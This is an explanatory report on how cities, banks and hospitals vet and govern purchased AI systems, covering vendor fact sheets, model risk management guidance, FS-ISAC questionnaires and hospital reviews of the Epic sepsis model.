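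The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete. Each government has to decide for itself whether the answers are true and good enough. In some places the law may limit how much vetting governments can do. In a GovAI Coalition Q&A document, someone from Portland passed on advice from the city's procurement team that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors.

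### What the 39 sheets reveal

Two of the researchers scored every sheet separately and then settled their disagreements. Their rubric, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, uses a scale of 1 to 3 to grade how much a vendor discloses. The table describes the three levels, with paraphrased examples from real sheets.

| Score | What the vendor discloses | Example on training data | Example on performance |
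|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing specific, or only reassurance | An object-detection company collected its data legally, using "proprietary methods" | An office chatbot shows "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | Some information, but without specifics or a method | A chatbot for residents learned from web pages that its government customers had published | An office chatbot scores 79.5% for giving correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90% |
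| 3 | Specific data and methods, and for performance also who tested the system and when | A writing assistant learns from a random sample of text from free individual accounts, after the vendor removes identifying details | None of the 39 |

A high score means only that the vendor's answers were informative. The product could still be poor, and the researchers did not test whether the answers were true.

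Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 earned the top mark. Many clearly described a specific task, such as helping staff process permits or detecting urban blight.

On training data, 22 vendors got the lowest mark, 10 got the middle one and 7 got the highest. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images". A city with harsh winters could not tell from this whether any showed a snow-covered street. The writing assistant's vendor gave a much more useful answer, which implied that it might train on a resident's complaint if an employee pasted the text into a free account. A city could respond by paying for business accounts.

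Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results. Most of them named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The other vendors gave figures but explained too little about their tests. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the test consisted mostly of easy questions, such as when the library opens, the system could score 90% and still get most questions about parking fines wrong. No vendor had tested its product on a publicly available dataset, which would have made it easier to compare with rivals.

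Some vendors answered the performance question with a marketing figure. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a manager but doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate. Asked about their responsible AI policies, many vendors left the space blank, supplied a broken link or replied that the work was "in progress".

The scores involve some judgement, because the researchers used a rubric that was not written for this form and had to decide which answers counted towards each grade. These vendors also joined the scheme voluntarily, so those that did not join may well disclose even less.

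### Why vendors disclose so little

Vendors are cautious about giving answers that could become public. One told the researchers that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone, including competitors, can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company sends to a government. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

Vendors also worried about legal risk, especially smaller ones with little legal support. The FactSheet includes a question about what biases the product exhibits, and a candid answer could put an admission on the public record, where a plaintiff's lawyer might find it.

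The registry also serves as a marketplace, and a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One small vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. So vendors filled many answers with sales language, such as a promise to "revolutionize government operations".

Other vendors did not know the answers. Many build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot find out what data that company used. Unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, the FactSheet is written as if one vendor can see the whole system. Several participants suggested changing the form, for example by letting vendors pick their underlying model from a standard list.

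A vendor can publish an error rate without revealing how its product works, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding results, though a reasonable one for withholding methods. It seems more likely that some vendors had no good test to report, or had results that would not help sales. The vendor that reported 79.5% and a missed target looks worse in the registry than a rival that claims "high accuracy", even if the wording hides a worse product. Vendors have little reason to give the real number as long as buyers accept both answers.

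### What buyers do with the answers

Some buyers do not want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. This is a sensible priority, but a buyer still needs performance results to know whether the product solves it.

Other officials want the detail but cannot interpret it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but could not tell whether the figures were good. The coalition leaves each city to decide what counts as a good score, and Kuehnert and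 colleagues found that many agencies rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead. In another case, a team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might invent answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could then ask who reviews the outputs, how many they see and what they look for. A privacy specialist told the researchers about a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" with the agency. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the sheets alone, and suggest that cities also use independent audits, pilots and tests.

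This is plausible but slightly overstates the form's value. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and partnered with its leaders. They give only a few accounts of conversations that went well, and they did not compare cities that followed up on vague answers with cities that did not. Small cities also often have no one who knows what to ask in a follow-up.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wants states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract. This would produce more sheets, but they would probably be just as vague unless the states also set a minimum standard, such as an error rate with the date of the test and a description of the questions used.

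### Purchases that skip the questions

The FactSheet and the contract templates fit best into a formal purchase, in which a city invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities most often get AI in other ways:

- **Purchasing cards.** Employees can buy inexpensive tools with a government card, up to a limit that varies from city to city.
- **Free tools.** An employee can open a service such as ChatGPT without buying anything.
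- **Donations.** Companies, foundations and universities give AI to cities. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
- **Piggyback contracts.** A city adopts a contract that another government has already signed with the vendor, often without negotiating new terms.

AI can also arrive in software the city already has, when a vendor adds a feature under an existing contract.

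Cities set spending limits so that officials can concentrate on the biggest purchases. A procurement director explained that the limits use price to sort projects by risk. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, though it may work well enough for office furniture. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information.

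Who finds out about a purchase also depends on existing rules. In one large city, departments such as the police did not have to consult IT staff before buying technology, and the IT director knew little about purchases below the spending limit. Another large city centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, even donations. A free product could therefore get a full review in the second city but none in the first.

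A city's older policies also affect what reviewers ask. Many IT reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with other software, on the assumption that the product did what its makers intended. Cities with privacy programmes were more likely to ask where the training data came from and whether people had consented to its use.

Piggybacking need not lower standards. If the first government negotiated good terms on AI, cities that adopt its contract get those terms without bargaining. The coalition now offers shared purchasing agreements through its AI Contract Hub, Andrews reports, which could help small cities considerably. However, each city that adopts a contract would still need to check that the product suits its residents, since a chatbot that works well in English may do badly where many people write to it in Vietnamese.

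Most of the seven cities in the study were medium-sized or large, and only three had an AI review at the time of the interviews. Practice has probably changed since then, but free and inexpensive tools are at least as common now.

### What San José can do about a poor answer

San José reviews every technology purchase, so its process covers much more than a review of formal tenders alone would. According to the city's handbook, procurement officers can use a short checklist to spot AI, and one item is whether the company advertises its product as "personalized", "tailored" or "adaptive". This helps catch products whose vendors do not call them AI. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) offers the same checklist to other agencies.

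Staff then estimate the risk, and only medium- and high-risk systems get a full review with an impact assessment. In a description of its process prepared for NIST, the City of San José says it also writes a protocol for how staff may use a system, lists approved systems that affect the public in an online register, and keeps monitoring the high-risk ones.

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires the department handling a purchase to get technical documents, such as a FactSheet, from the vendor if the city's digital privacy officer requests them. If a vendor claimed 90% accuracy for a residents' chatbot without further explanation, the privacy officer could ask for the test questions and the wrong answers. City staff could also write their own 200 questions and mark the replies. If the chatbot did well on rubbish collection but badly on building permits,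 the usage protocol could limit it to questions about rubbish collection.

The policy bans some uses regardless of the vendor's answers, including covert face recognition, software that infers people's emotions from their faces, and fully automated decisions that substantially affect someone's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report the harm within 24 hours. The city must stop using a system that no longer brings a benefit, unless the chief information officer grants an exception. A vendor that breaks the policy while running a system for the city may be in breach of contract.

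These powers are stronger than those most questionnaires give a buyer. But the policy sets no minimum standard for a FactSheet, and it doesn't specify whether the privacy officer, who coordinates reviews, can block a purchase that a department wants.

### The vendor agreement

A city that cannot get a good answer from a vendor before it buys can try to secure one in the contract. The coalition's AI Vendor Agreement is a set of clauses that a city can add to its usual terms. According to Johnson and colleagues, it requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. With these terms, the buyer of the chatbot could measure its accuracy once residents were using it, rather than having to rely on the 90% figure.

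Most cities in the study planned to adopt only the clauses that mattered most to them. Some vendors refused to change their contracts at all. The agreement has no effect when a city buys a tool with a purchasing card, because the city accepts the vendor's standard terms.

A right to audit is useful only if someone has the time and skill to use it. When one city wanted to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on testing, so the city's staff had to develop their own measures. Many other employees thought such testing was the vendor's job, though a vendor has little incentive to report that its product is failing.

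### When a review changed the outcome

In one medium-sized city, a review stopped a purchase. The city council had adopted a policy that required AI reviews and treated certain answers as unacceptable. A vendor told the chief data officer, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", so she decided that the city would not buy the product. The account is anonymous and comes from the official who made the decision, so outsiders cannot judge whether the product was any good.

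Rebecca had the authority to turn the vendor down, and the council's policy gave her backing if colleagues objected. In other cities, reviewers could not decide what the city bought, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. A better questionnaire would have made little difference there.

A frank answer can also improve how a city uses a product. One vendor of autonomous drones told a city where they performed poorly, and the city rewrote its rules to keep them out of those environments. This is the best evidence in either study for treating disclosure as a conversation, because the vendor admitted a weakness and still kept its customer.

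Cities find it harder to act once they depend on a product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But employees in several cities struggled to switch off new AI features in the office software their colleagues needed every day.

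## Model risk committees in banks

Large American banks were reviewing mathematical models long before they began buying chatbots. A bank uses models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate how much it could lose in a bad year, and a faulty model can cost it billions of dollars. Model risk management is the practice of listing these models, testing them and monitoring how they perform. The reviewers usually have formal power to restrict a model, which many city officials who vet AI lack, and government examiners can read the reviewers' files.

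### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, set out the practice in April 2011 in joint guidance that bankers call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance, which banks usually call the three lines of defence. The business unit that builds or buys a model is the first line and is accountable for how the model performs. A separate risk group, the second line, validates the model and can limit its use. Internal audit, the third line, checks that the other two do their jobs. An auditor might pick 20 models and check whether the risk group had validated each one before the bank relied on it, but would not rebuild the models.

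The model inventory lists each of the bank's models with its purpose, owner, known weaknesses and latest validation. If a credit bureau announces an error in its scores, the bank can look up every model that uses them.

To validate a model, the risk group checks whether the model's design and data suit its purpose, a quality supervisors call "conceptual soundness". The group also compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The risk group keeps monitoring the model while the bank uses it. Supervisors describe good validation as "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its builders and have enough standing to force changes.

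SR 11-7 let banks give control over models to individuals, committees or both. Many large banks have a model risk committee of senior people from the risk, finance and business departments. The committee can approve a model, approve it with conditions or send it back. It may also let a business use a model temporarily before validation is complete, usually with a deadline and limits on what the model may do.

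This system can fail even when the bank follows the steps. In January 2012, validators at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much a trading portfolio could lose. The model cut the estimate roughly in half while the traders were exceeding their limit. According to the bank's 2013 report, staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied in data by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average. The validators had noted that the manual process was prone to error, but approved the model with a plan to automate the process later. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

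### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and the parts of validation, but leaves much more to each bank's judgment.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks in general | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
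| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, so not simple arithmetic or most fixed rules |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. Rules they adopted in 2021 already said that guidance does not bind banks the way a law does. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so an examiner can object, for example, that nobody has tested the model that prices a bank's mortgages.

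In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay within it, so the guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not its generative chatbot. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, therefore warns banks not to treat the footnote as a reprieve.

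The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) argues that both versions of the guidance have limits for generative AI, whose risks go beyond traditional model risk. This is probably right, because a credit model produces a number that someone can later compare with a repayment record, while a chatbot produces sentences and an agent may also move money. In April the agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

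The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, gave the agency's examiners a more specific framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The OCC intends it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do and the freedom it has. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

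Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may record what each system is for, which data it can reach, what it may do and when a person must step in, both before deployment and after a material change. These records are optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements, but the law firm expects it to show banks what examiners are likely to consider.

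### FS-ISAC's questionnaire

A bank that buys generative AI also has to question the vendor. FS-ISAC, a membership body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, offers a spreadsheet for this, the Generative AI Vendor Evaluation and Qualitative Risk Assessment. FS-ISAC's accompanying *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) lists contributors from large firms such as Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard, and much smaller ones such as Bank of Hope.

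The bank begins by rating its planned use from 1 to 3 in each of five areas:

- the use case itself
- how closely the product will connect to the bank's business
- its use of confidential data
- how much the bank would suffer if the product failed
- the potential for exposure

The highest of the five ratings determines how many questions the vendor gets. A product with four 1s and a single 3 goes to Level 3. Averaging the ratings would have put it near the bottom of the scale and could have hidden a serious risk.

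| Level | Typical use | Questions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research or education | The underlying model, privacy notices, basic security, the vendor's own suppliers |
| 2 | Output that feeds into business processes, or confidential data in prompts | Legal compliance, security flaws, model validation, the vendor's content moderation |
| 3 | Content for customers, or critical business processes | Data retention, change management, audits, logs, protection against data leaks |

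The questions fall under seven headings: general information; data privacy, retention and deletion; model training, validation and maintenance; information security; technology integration; the vendor's own suppliers; and legal and regulatory compliance. A separate, optional questionnaire for the employees who want the product can reveal uses that the vendor doesn't know about.

By default, questions about change management appear only at Level 3, although a vendor may replace the model behind a Level 2 product just as suddenly. Banks can move questions between levels, and these would be good ones to move to Level 2. FS-ISAC published the guide in February 2024, before agents were common, and none of its seven headings is specifically about what an agent may do.

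The spreadsheet combines the vendor's answers into a report but does not rate the vendor's risk. Each bank does that by its own method, so the form, like the SIG templates, gives little help to a small bank that has no good method.

### The rules on suppliers and the Treasury framework

FS-ISAC's guide draws on guidance about vendors that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly in June 2023. 360factors, a risk-software company, describes that guidance as based on principles and scaled to the risk of each relationship. The guidance covers five stages of a vendor relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The questionnaire belongs mostly to due diligence, so a bank that never revisits the answers neglects the later stages, when a vendor is most likely to change its model. The bank also remains responsible for activities it outsources,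 so it can't excuse a wrong answer to a customer by blaming the vendor.

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released a more detailed resource, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework to finance. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a firm first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The answers determine its adoption stage, and the stage determines which of 230 control objectives apply. A bank testing one internal tool therefore has fewer objectives to meet than one using AI throughout its business.

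The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group that developed the framework, says the framework includes sample controls and the evidence a firm should have for them. This could help with the problem FS-ISAC leaves open, since a reviewer who knows what good evidence looks like can more easily reject a vague answer.

The Treasury framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners, auditors and contract lawyers will refer to it. That is plausible, because people who must judge an unfamiliar system tend to use an existing list. However, part of the framework was soon out of date. According to KPMG, its references include SR 11-7, which the agencies withdrew less than two months after the framework's release.

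### A bank adds a chatbot to customer service

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees, payments and lost cards. A vendor supplies one that uses another company's language model. FS-ISAC's method puts the chatbot at Level 3 because it interacts with customers. The 2026 guidance does not cover the chatbot, but the bank still sends it to the model risk group because that group knows how to test systems.

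Validators can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. They might write 1,000 questions whose answers they know from the bank's documents, and have experienced staff mark the replies. If 30 are wrong, the error rate is 3%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean about 300 wrong answers if customers asked similar questions. Validators can also rephrase the questions, ask them in Spanish and try to trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's details.

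The average doesn't show that some errors are much more harmful than others. A wrong opening time is a nuisance, but a chatbot that tells a customer they can wait until next week to report a lost debit card could cost them hundreds of dollars. US rules generally limit the customer's liability to $50 if they report the loss within two business days of noticing it, and to $500 if they report it later. The validators should therefore set a much stricter error limit for questions about lost cards than for questions about opening times.

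It is difficult to rule out rare errors by testing. If the validators ask 300 questions about lost cards and find no dangerous answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need to ask about 3,000 questions and find no dangerous answers.

Validators can do much less to assess a language model's conceptual soundness. With a traditional credit model, they can often see which facts about a borrower raise or lower the score. The maker of a commercial language model usually withholds its inner workings and most details of its training data, and even full access would not let the bank fully explain every reply. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still says it is sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data. A paper from Google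 recommends that supervisors also give weight to tests of a model's outputs and to "grounding", which means tying answers to reliable documents. Google sells language models and would benefit from this approach, but a bank that cannot look inside the model has few alternatives.

Validation also covers only the version the bank tested. Suppose the model's owner updates it without notice and the error rate rises from 3% to 5%. Staff who check 100 conversations a week would expect to find about three errors before the update and five after, a difference they could easily put down to chance. Rerunning the original 1,000 questions every night would work better, because the number of errors should rise from about 30 to about 50 and staff could see which answers had changed. This test would still not cover questions outside the original set.

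A model risk committee has good reason to attach three kinds of limit to a product like this.

With a human check, an employee reads each reply the chatbot drafts before it goes out. The OCC's framework distinguishes this from a weaker arrangement in which a person monitors the system and can intervene. Reading every reply takes up much of the time the chatbot would save.

The chatbot can read the bank's public fee schedule but can't see account balances or move money, so an attacker who takes control of it gains very little. However, it also can't tell a customer why a particular payment failed, which may be what most customers want to know.

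To provide a fixed version, the vendor agrees to keep the model the bank tested and to give notice before replacing it. Vendors eventually retire old models, so this gives the bank time to test the next one. An old version may also miss safety improvements.

Banks would like vendors to make such limits easier to impose. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's financial markets, recommends that vendors give notice of new AI features, release them separately from unrelated updates, and let customers switch them off. Separate releases are especially useful because a bank may otherwise have to accept an unreviewed chatbot to get an urgent security fix.

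In this example, the committee might approve the chatbot for drafting replies only, and allow direct answers about fees and opening times after three months of good results. Employees could keep handling questions about lost cards for longer. Many financial firms had taken a similar position by 2024, when the US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* reported that respondents were cautious about using generative AI widely with customers.

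### FinCo, Mastercard and JPMorgan

FinCo, the financial firm where a low-risk prototype waited six months for approval, is the best-documented case of a review that became too slow. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that before any proposal reached a committee, the firm spent almost a year on an AI policy and consulted hundreds of people, but the policy was out of date when it was finished. The committees then met on fixed dates, so low-risk requests moved no faster than high-risk ones. Members who worried about risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new uses. Some vendors bypassed the process and pitched directly to business leaders whose requests were stuck.

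The committees reviewed proposals, and some of their caution may have been justified, but they spent limited attention on harmless prototypes. A leader at another large financial firm told the researchers, "The biggest risk is that we move too slowly." That claim is too strong for a system that can move customers' money, but it fairly describes what happened at FinCo.

Mastercard, a payments network rather than a bank, sends only potentially high-risk projects to its AI and Data Council, so its routine projects should avoid the wait that such projects faced at FinCo. The council is co-chaired by the executive who protects the data and the one who wants to use it, so neither runs the review alone.

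JPMorgan Chase has tried to influence its suppliers before it reviews their products. In April 2025 its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter urging them to give security at least as much priority as launching new products. He wrote that suppliers had suffered several incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut off some of the affected suppliers. He also wanted continuous evidence that safeguards work, because an annual compliance check can miss a great deal.

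One of Opet's examples was an AI tool that organises employees' calendars by connecting directly to the company's email. Even if the tool had read-only access, an attacker who took it over could read confidential messages. A questionnaire might reveal that the vendor encrypts its data and trains its staff, but the larger problem is how much access the bank gives the tool.

JPMorgan, like Microsoft, is a big enough customer to make such demands. The letter concerned security rather than the quality of a product's answers, and it did not name the suppliers at fault or set a deadline. There is little public evidence of how many suppliers changed their products in response.

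### Why banks take these reviews seriously

Bank examiners can demand the model inventory, the validation reports and the committee's minutes, and interview the people who wrote them. If they find serious weaknesses, they can order the bank to fix them, lower its confidential rating or recommend formal action. A low rating can delay a merger or a new line of business. A validator who objects to an executive's favourite project can therefore point out that an examiner may read the objection later. Reviewers at Microsoft or in most cities have no comparable outside support.

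Examiners are using this access to ask about AI. By June 2026, they had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), so these materials reach many small banks below the $30 billion line. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

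Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools without waiting for new rules. Patrick Harker led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, so he knows these tools well. JPMorgan's 2012 losses only partly support his argument. The OCC later fined the bank $300 million, partly for its poor development and use of models, but a Senate investigation found that OCC examiners had missed warning signs before the losses became public.

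Examiners may also be growing less willing to criticise banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If examiners can object only to large and obvious dangers, a bank's validators lose some leverage over the smaller faults they are supposed to catch early.

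The public can't easily judge how well any of this works. Examination findings are confidential by law, and banks rarely publish what their committees reject. Customers benefit from a review that has consequences, but they usually can't tell that it took place.

### Delay and the advantage of large vendors

Banks complain that these reviews hold up useful systems. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) told the White House that the government should clarify how model and supplier guidance applies to AI, and give more weight to innovation. It also wanted agency staff to be better trained in AI, to remove what it called ungrounded concerns. The association represents banks that would save money from lighter supervision, but an examiner who doesn't understand a system may well demand documents that protect nobody. Delaying a system that would have caught fraud also harms the victims of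 that fraud.

The April revision gave banks more flexibility but left them with no agreed standard for validating a chatbot. A confident bank may do less validation, while a cautious one may do more than it needs to because it can't predict what an examiner will accept.

Reviews can also favour large vendors, because much of the work is the same for a small product as for a large one. An established cloud company has a compliance department and many certificates, and the bank has probably vetted it already. A start-up with a better chatbot may have to answer the full questionnaire for the first time and wait months for a contract. FS-ISAC's tiers reduce this work for minor uses, but not for the customer-facing products that a start-up may most want to sell.

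Small banks have a similar disadvantage. If a thorough validation costs $100,000, a bank with ten million customers pays one cent per customer, and a bank with 20,000 customers pays five dollars. Respondents told the Treasury in 2024 that smaller firms lacked resources and depended on outside suppliers. The International Trade and Forfaiting Association's *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025) warns that the knowledge gap between vendors and financial firms is widening and that existing controls may stifle adoption.

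Size does not make a vendor's product safer, however, and a large vendor may be the least willing to share its test results or keep an old version running for one customer. A start-up that agrees to both could be the better choice. Small banks could also split the cost of testing a product that many of them use, provided that each still checked it against its own fees and policies. Shared testing would help most with faults that vary little between banks, such as vulnerability to prompt injection.

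## AI review boards in hospitals

Hospitals test predictive models much as banks do, by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, but usually no government examiner reads the results. Many hospitals now have a committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and managers that decides which AI tools may influence patients' care.

Hospitals review AI tools themselves partly because much clinical software reaches them without a regulator's approval. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that counts as a medical device, but the law exempts many tools that only advise a clinician. Also, a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another because the patients, laboratory routines and record-keeping differ.

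### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

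Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 27,697 of their own patients and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospital stays.

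Epic had not miscalculated, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert that follows the order.

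Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more patients, and the choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and compared it with the first version. The table also includes the range from earlier outside studies, as reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

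| | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2018) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021; 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier studies; 0.65 to 0.84 at the four systems |
| Version 2 (2022) | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems |

Epic's figures for the new version proved largely accurate, and the new version beat the old one on every measure at all four health systems. But a hospital that relied on the AUC alone would have chosen a poor alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases.

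False alarms also remained common. Suppose a hospital with results like Michigan's has 10,000 patient stays, 400 of them with sepsis. The model would flag about 1,850 patients, and 240 of them would develop sepsis. It would miss the other 160 sepsis cases. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

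Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that installs it unchanged. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### How Duke reviews a model

Duke University's health system in North Carolina started a committee in January 2021 to review algorithms that support clinical decisions, whether Duke built or bought them. The health system described the review process in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* the following year.

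**Intake.** The team that wants the alert registers it and states what it is for, who will use it and what they will do when it goes off. The committee assigns it a risk level. A simple formula that doctors already widely use needs less scrutiny than a model that has learned patterns from data.

The committee wants evidence that the alert will help patients, works fairly across groups, suits the people who will use it and complies with regulations. For a purchased model, the vendor supplies much of this evidence.

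Data scientists test the model locally by running it on the hospital's past records and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. They can do this separately for men and women, for example, or for each hospital in the system. This is how a hospital would find that it needs a threshold of 14 instead of 37.

The next stage is **silent running**, in which the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the results. This can expose faults that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to be useful. It also avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues describe. Doctors who see an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify sepsis, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

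If the alert performs well enough in silent testing, a limited group of clinicians uses it while the team measures its effects. The committee reviews these effects before allowing general use. An accurate alert may still fail at this stage, for example if the nurses who receive it are too busy to respond.

After launch, the team keeps checking the model's performance, because patients and treatments change. A model that no longer works has to be repaired or switched off.

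In April 2020, the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model because Covid-19 patients with fevers were setting off large numbers of spurious alerts, according to a letter that the committee's chair and other researchers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A vendor's certificate would not have helped, because the software had not changed. The hospital later resumed using the first version of the model for alerts, then switched to the second in late 2024.

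Few hospitals publish how often they refuse a model. Duke's article reported that the committee was managing 52 models in 2022, but that count doesn't show how many it turned down or required developers to change. Stanford Health Care in California has disclosed more. In 2024 its data science team described assessments of six proposed AI tools, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The team simulates how much a tool would help given the available staff, projects its costs and reviews its ethics. The results suggest that Stanford's approval is not automatic, although six is a small number and the other four tools may have been waiting or may have lacked money.

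### How many hospitals test their models

The best national evidence comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers to the 2024 survey from 2,253 hospitals, about half of those invited. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some of it for accuracy with data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race than another.

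Fewer hospitals tested most of what they used. The table gives the share that had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Epic customers | 80% | 64% | 63% |
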